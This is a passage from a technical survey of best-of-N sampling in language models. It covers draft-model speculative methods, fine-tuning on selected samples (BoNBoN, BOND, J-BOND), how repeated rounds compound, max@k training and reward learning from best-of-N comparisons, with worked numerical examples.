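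On mathematics and science benchmarks, the method was more accurate than soft best-of-N with the draft model alone. In some settings it was also more accurate than soft best-of-N with the base model, and it reduced latency by up to 28%. Accuracy doesn't measure how closely the method samples the target, since a biased sampler can answer more questions correctly than an exact one.

The problem is more serious when the draft model almost never writes a step that the base model favours. If the base model writes a step 10% of the time and the draft model writes it 0.1% of the time, the step's correction factor is 100, but sixteen samples from the draft model will usually not include it, so there is nothing to correct. In October 2026, Rowan and Khisti's *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* proposed using several draft models and dividing the base model's probability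 by the average of theirs. If a second draft model writes the step 19.9% of the time, the average is 10% and the factor is 1. Each step then needs only one draft model that can produce it.

The drawback is that every draft model has to compute the probability of every candidate. Rowan and Khisti prove that these weights minimise their upper bound on the KL divergence, but not necessarily the divergence itself. They tested three draft models of 1.5 billion parameters on 100 prompts from each of two benchmarks. With the same total number of candidates, the method was competitive with using a single well-chosen draft. The reason to use several drafts is therefore to protect against a poor choice of draft model.

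*Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a similar-looking method that has no fixed target of this kind. It uses the reward to decide whether to keep the small model's step or have the large model write another. The result is a mixture of the two models' distributions in proportions that depend on the reward. Geuter and colleagues note that the method guarantees only that the expected reward is at least as high as the small model's, provided the large model's is too. That may be enough for someone who wants good answers with less compute, but not for a task that requires sampling from a particular distribution.

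## Training on selected samples and repeating the selection

Every method so far spends extra computation each time someone wants an answer. A developer can instead train the model to imitate its own best-of-N output, so that a single draw is as good as a selected sample and needs no scorer. Suppose the developer runs best-of-16 on 20,000 training prompts, which takes 320,000 generations. Each later answer then costs one generation instead of 16, so these generations pay for themselves after about 21,000 answers. (The training itself adds to the cost.)

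### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest method trains the model to make the winning responses more probable. It minimises the average of −log π(y) over the winners, where π(y) is the probability the trained model gives to response y. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, this average is lowest when π is exactly the best-of-N distribution.

*Llama 2* (2023) describes how Meta used this method for its chat models. In each round, Meta sampled K answers to each prompt from the most recent model, scored them with its best reward model at the time, and fine-tuned on the top answers. It used this method alone for the early versions and later added reinforcement learning on top. Only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated the answers. The smaller models then trained on the answers selected from its samples, according to *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023).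 That paper's own version collected 2,048 answers per round, each the highest-reward answer out of 32, and sampling from the current model was far more sample-efficient than always sampling from the starting one.

Current versions often use a pass-or-fail reward. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes RAFT, which draws several responses to each prompt and typically keeps the correct ones. If a developer keeps every correct response and skips prompts that have none, the target is the proposal restricted to correct responses, regardless of the number of draws. However, the number of draws affects which prompts contribute. If the model solves a prompt 5% of the time, four draws include a correct response only 19% of the time, so hard prompts supply little training data.

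Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that the literature documents the practical details poorly, including the choice of prompts and reward model.

### Using the worst sample as well

Fine-tuning on only the highest-reward response in each set of N discards the other N − 1. Gui and colleagues found that this improved the model only marginally with N = 8. Their method, BoNBoN, also trains on the worst response in each set.

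The method uses the fact that we can calculate how strongly best-of-N favours the best response over the worst. At rank u, the logarithm of the density ratio is log N + (N − 1)·log u. By the light-bulb argument, −log u averages 1/N for the best of N responses and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N for the worst. The logarithms of their density ratios therefore differ on average by

(N − 1)·(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1))

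which is 18.1 nats for N = 8. BoNBoN minimises

α × (average of −log π(best)) + (1 − α) × (average of (gap − target)²)

where the target is the difference above and the gap is the amount by which training has raised log π(best) − log π(worst). On its own, the gap term lets the model make both responses less probable, as long as the worst loses more. Gui and colleagues found that the probability then tends to move to very long responses. The winner term prevents this. They set α to 0.005, which makes the two terms contribute about equally.

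In experiments with the Pythia model, BoNBoN reached win rates of around 85%, compared with a theoretical 88.9% for best-of-8, without the large increase in response length that some other methods caused. The experiments used the same reward model to select the training pairs and score the results, so they test how well the trained model imitates selection, not whether the reward is right.

Gui and colleagues say that the best-of-N distribution minimizes both terms, but it only approximately minimizes the gap term. The squared error penalizes every pair whose gap differs from the target, and best-of-N matches the target only on average. For N = 2, with both responses from the same set, the gap term's minimum is a tilt by exp(2u), which has a win rate of 65.7%, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2.

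### Matching the whole distribution

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2025), in *BOND*, train the model to minimise a mixture of two KL divergences:

(1 − β)·KL(best-of-N ‖ model) + β·KL(model ‖ best-of-N)

The *forward* divergence, on the left, averages over best-of-N's outputs and mainly penalises the model for failing to produce responses that best-of-N returns. The *backward* divergence averages over the model's own outputs and mainly penalises it for producing responses that best-of-N almost never returns.

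In the five-response example, best-of-16 almost never returns A. If a model returns A 5% of the time and otherwise matches best-of-16, the forward divergence is 0.05 nats and the backward divergence is 0.53. If the model instead never returns E, which best-of-16 returns 15% of the time, the forward divergence is infinite and the backward one is 0.16.

Minimising the forward part is the same as fine-tuning on winners. Minimising the backward part is reinforcement learning with log u as the reward and a KL penalty of strength 1/(N − 1). This matches the earlier result that best-of-N tilts the distribution by log rank. The backward part needs each response's rank but no best-of-N winners. BOND estimates the rank by scoring a few more samples from the starting model.

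Sessa and colleagues tested three values of β on news summarisation, with N = 4, 8 and 16. Training on an equal mixture of the forward and backward divergences kept both low, while training on either one alone left the other higher. The mixture also raised the log rank about as much as the backward divergence alone, and more than the forward divergence alone. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* describes a similar method that uses only the backward divergence.

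Best-of-N is hard to imitate directly when N is large. Each selected sample requires N draws, and the density ratio magnifies errors in the estimated ranks because it raises the rank to the power N − 1. Estimating a rank of 0.95 as 0.97 multiplies the ratio by 1.06 at N = 4 and by 3.7 at N = 64. Sessa and colleagues therefore use a small N and repeat the imitation.

### How rounds of selection compound

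Suppose a model imitates best-of-N perfectly. Its outputs then have a rank of at most u, measured against the original model, with probability u^N. If we draw M outputs from it and keep the best, all M have a rank of at most u with probability

(u^N)^M = u^(NM)

If a model perfectly imitates best-of-N, then best-of-M sampling from it gives the same distribution as best-of-NM from the original model. T rounds of best-of-N, each followed by perfect imitation, therefore give best-of-N^T. Three rounds at N = 4 match best-of-64 but take 12 draws per training prompt instead of 64.

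The next table uses N = 4 throughout. The KL column gives the usual upper bound. The last two columns use responses A to E and assume that E, the top scorer, is worthless.

| Rounds | Equivalent to | Draws per prompt | KL bound, in nats | Probability of E | Mean true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best-of-4 | 4 | 0.64 | 4% | 2.92 |
| 2 | Best-of-16 | 8 | 1.84 | 15% | 3.22 |
| 3 | Best-of-64 | 12 | 3.17 | 47% | 2.10 |
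| 4 | Best-of-256 | 16 | 4.55 | 92% | 0.31 |

Errors in the reward compound at the same rate as the selection. Each round of best-of-4 can make an overrated response up to four times as likely, so three rounds can make it up to 64 times as likely. Overoptimisation can therefore set in as it would at N = 64, even though the developer never runs anything stronger than best-of-4. The developer should choose the number of rounds the same way as N, by measuring true reward after each round and keeping the earlier models. Selection at run time multiplies too, so best-of-4 on a model that already imitates best-of-16 also gives best-of-64.

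Measuring only how far each round moves the model can be misleading, because KL divergences don't add across rounds. Three rounds of 0.64 nats each move the model 3.17 nats from the original.

The calculation assumes that each new model perfectly imitates best-of-4 sampling from its predecessor. Suppose instead that it behaves like best-of-4 half the time and like its predecessor the other half. After three rounds, the model's win rate against the original is 86.5%, about the same as best-of-6, compared with 98.5% under perfect imitation. A top-ranked response becomes 15.6 times as likely as it was under the original model, rather than 64 times.

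Four draws on one prompt are also far too few for perfect imitation. They include E only 4% of the time, so for most prompts the training data lacks the best response. The model has to learn from other prompts what good responses have in common. The figure of 12 draws is therefore realistic only with many related prompts, and a model that generalises poorly will not reach it.

The rule also assumes the same reward in every round, which was not the case for Llama 2. Two rounds of best-of-4 with the same reward give a 94% win rate, but if the rounds use unrelated rewards, the win rate is 80% on each reward. Changing the reward between rounds therefore weakens the selection, but it also makes one reward's errors less likely to compound.

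### Running many small rounds

J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, runs continuously instead of in separate rounds. It trains the model towards the best-of-2 distribution of an *anchor*, a slowly moving average of the model's own past weights. For each prompt, it draws one response from the model and two from the anchor. Two samples are too few to estimate a rank, so the model's response gets a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor samples and 0 otherwise. A median response scores below both a quarter of the time, so its average reward is −(log 16)/4, which equals log 0.5, the correct log rank.

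With the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, J-BOND achieved a higher reward at a given KL divergence than a standard reinforcement learning method tested at four penalty strengths. J-BOND's reward keeps rising without a fixed penalty strength, which Sessa and colleagues present as an advantage. This is also a danger when the reward is imperfect, because the method has no criterion for when to stop.

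Yang, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Faster WIND*, worked out what happens when the rounds repeat indefinitely. If each round starts from the previous winners alone, the model eventually returns only top-scoring responses, which for A to E means always E. If each round also mixes in some of the original model, the process can settle at an equilibrium of a game in which each player maximises its expected log rank among the other's outputs, minus a penalty for moving away from the original model. They replaced log rank with win rate, which gives nearly the same solution when the penalty is small and is easier to optimise. The resulting algorithm matched or beat J-BOND on various benchmarks and was more efficient in sampling and training.

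### Training a model for use under best-of-N

If users will still run best-of-N on the trained model, the model that performs best on a single draw may not perform best after selection.

Poiani, Bernasconi and Celli (2026) illustrate this in *Theoretical Foundations of max@k Reinforcement Learning* with a safe and a risky way to attempt a task. In a slightly simplified version of their example, a safe attempt always earns 0.5, and a risky one earns 1 a quarter of the time and otherwise 0. The model chooses between the two independently on each draw, and the table gives the average best score.

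| Probability of a risky attempt | One draw | Best of 2 | Best of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.68 |

With one draw, the model should always choose the safe option, but with four draws it should choose the risky one three-quarters of the time. Under best-of-N, a failed attempt does little harm if another candidate succeeds, so it helps for the candidates to vary.

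If the attempts run one after another, a model that sees earlier results can do better still. With two attempts, it can choose the safe option first and take the risk only if the first attempt succeeded, which gives 0.625 in this example. Poiani and colleagues prove that adapting in this way can raise the expected best score by about 24% on some tasks with many attempts, even compared with a fixed plan for each attempt. The model needs to remember only the best score so far and its progress in the current attempt. They also prove that learning the best strategy for K attempts takes about K times as many samples as ordinary reinforcement learning, because small probabilities of a large reward now matter and the learner has to estimate them more precisely.

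Ordinary training can make a model worse for best-of-N. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model to pass as many tests as possible in one attempt. On CodeContests, a set of programming problems, its success rate rose from 21.1% to 25.7% with one attempt but fell from 54.1% to 51.6% with 128 attempts. The trained model's outputs were less varied, so it almost never produced some correct programs that it had occasionally written before training.

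Their remedy is to maximise *max@k*, the expected best reward among k samples. Training draws n responses and credits each one with the best reward in every subset of size k that contains it. Suppose four programs pass 0%, 20%, 50% and 100% of the tests, and k is 2. Each program belongs to three pairs, and the best scores in those pairs add up to 1.7, 1.7, 2.0 and 3.0. The two weakest programs get equal credit, and the largest gap is between the top program and the other three.

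Training systems often reuse responses from a slightly older version of the model, so Bagirov and colleagues also derived an approximate correction for the difference between versions. With the correction, the average best score among 128 programs rose from 0.619 to 0.710 on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, but only from 0.710 to 0.718 on CodeContests. Four other methods with similar aims scored below the untrained model on CodeContests, so choosing the right objective doesn't guarantee an improvement.

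Training a model to succeed at least once in many attempts can also reduce its single-attempt accuracy, even on pass-or-fail tasks. On any one prompt, making a correct answer more likely improves both measures. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows that the conflict arises between prompts. If p is the success rate on a prompt, training for k attempts multiplies that prompt's influence by k(1 − p)^(k−1). With k = 8, this is 5.6 for a prompt the model solves 5% of the time and less than a millionth for one it solves 90% of the time.

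An update that helps the hard prompt can therefore lower the success rate on the easy one, with almost nothing in training to counteract it. If the success rates change from 5% and 90% to 10% and 80%, average accuracy falls from 47.5% to 45% for one attempt but rises from 67% to 78% for eight. A developer whose system sometimes has time for only one attempt, or has no reliable scorer for some prompts, should measure accuracy with one attempt as well as with several.

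In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) seek a high win rate for a trained model against the original when both use best-of-N. They prove that ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can reach the best solution if the developer first transforms the reward. Their method converts each score to a rank u, using 100 responses per prompt from the original model, and then applies a function to the rank. The functions u and log u are optimal or nearly so for single draws but fall short for best-of-4, where exp(10u) comes close to the best possible. Because exp(10u) increases more between ranks 0.9 and 1 than between 0 and 0.9, training concentrates on the top responses.

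In experiments with Google's PaLM 2, this raised the best-of-4 win rate by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarisation over the best competing method. A larger reward model judged the comparisons, and it agreed with human preferences about 77% of the time. Concentrating on the top ranks also makes the method depend more on the scorer's accuracy at those ranks.

### Learning a reward from best-of-N comparisons

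Developers also use best-of-N to make training data for reward models. They draw N responses, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with either the worst response or another chosen at random. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (May 2026) asked what a Bradley–Terry reward model learns from such pairs.

In the simplest case, a reward model is trained on pairs in which the preferred response is a best-of-N sample and the rejected one is a fresh draw from the proposal. With unlimited data, the learned reward is the logarithm of best-of-N's density ratio to the proposal, plus a constant. It ranks responses correctly, but the gaps between its scores depend on how the developer made the pairs. For A to E, whose true rewards are one point apart, the learned gaps at N = 4 are 2.41, 1.07, 0.49 and 0.15, from the bottom up. This doesn't affect best-of-N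 selection, which uses only the ranking, but soft best-of-N and other methods that use the size of scores would treat D and E as almost equal.

When both responses come from the same set of candidates, the chosen one always has the higher true reward. A model with unbounded scores could then keep improving its fit by widening the score gaps indefinitely. For models with bounded scores, Pukdee and colleagues prove that the learned reward approaches the one learned from independent draws as N grows.

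A larger N has two opposing effects on how much data a reward model needs. The learned gaps grow roughly in proportion to N, so a small estimation error is less likely to reverse a ranking. But the comparisons become less varied. In the A to E example at N = 16, the worst candidate is A in 99.97% of sets, so best-against-worst pairs almost never compare B with C.

Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are scarce and a small N when generation is the main cost. In simulations, a larger N was more accurate with few pairs, but N = 2 did at least as well with 8,192 or more. With real prompts and Llama responses, 2,048 pairs at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs at N = 2, though the N = 2 setup needed half as many generated responses. In that experiment, a small N never became more accurate than a large one as the number of pairs grew.

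The advice about scarce labels depends on how much work each label takes. A knockout tournament needs N − 1 comparisons to find the best of N. The paper's figure of about log₂ N is the number of rounds. The 2,048 pairs at N = 16 would therefore need 30,720 judgements, compared with 8,192 at N = 2. A large N saves labelling effort only if a judge can pick the best of many candidates at a glance, as may be possible with images.

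The other recommendation concerns the proposal. The learned gap between two responses grows faster with N when the proposal puts more probability on responses ranked between them, so a developer who mainly needs to separate harmful answers from acceptable ones should include many mediocre answers. In an experiment on safety data with N = 4, adding low-scoring responses improved accuracy, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially. On school mathematics, removing some medium-scoring responses helped. Pukdee and colleagues explain that the model's responses were already strong, so even the medium ones scored above the plausible mistakes that the reward model had to detect. The right mixture therefore depends on how highly a model's responses score, and a developer would need to test it on held-out comparisons.
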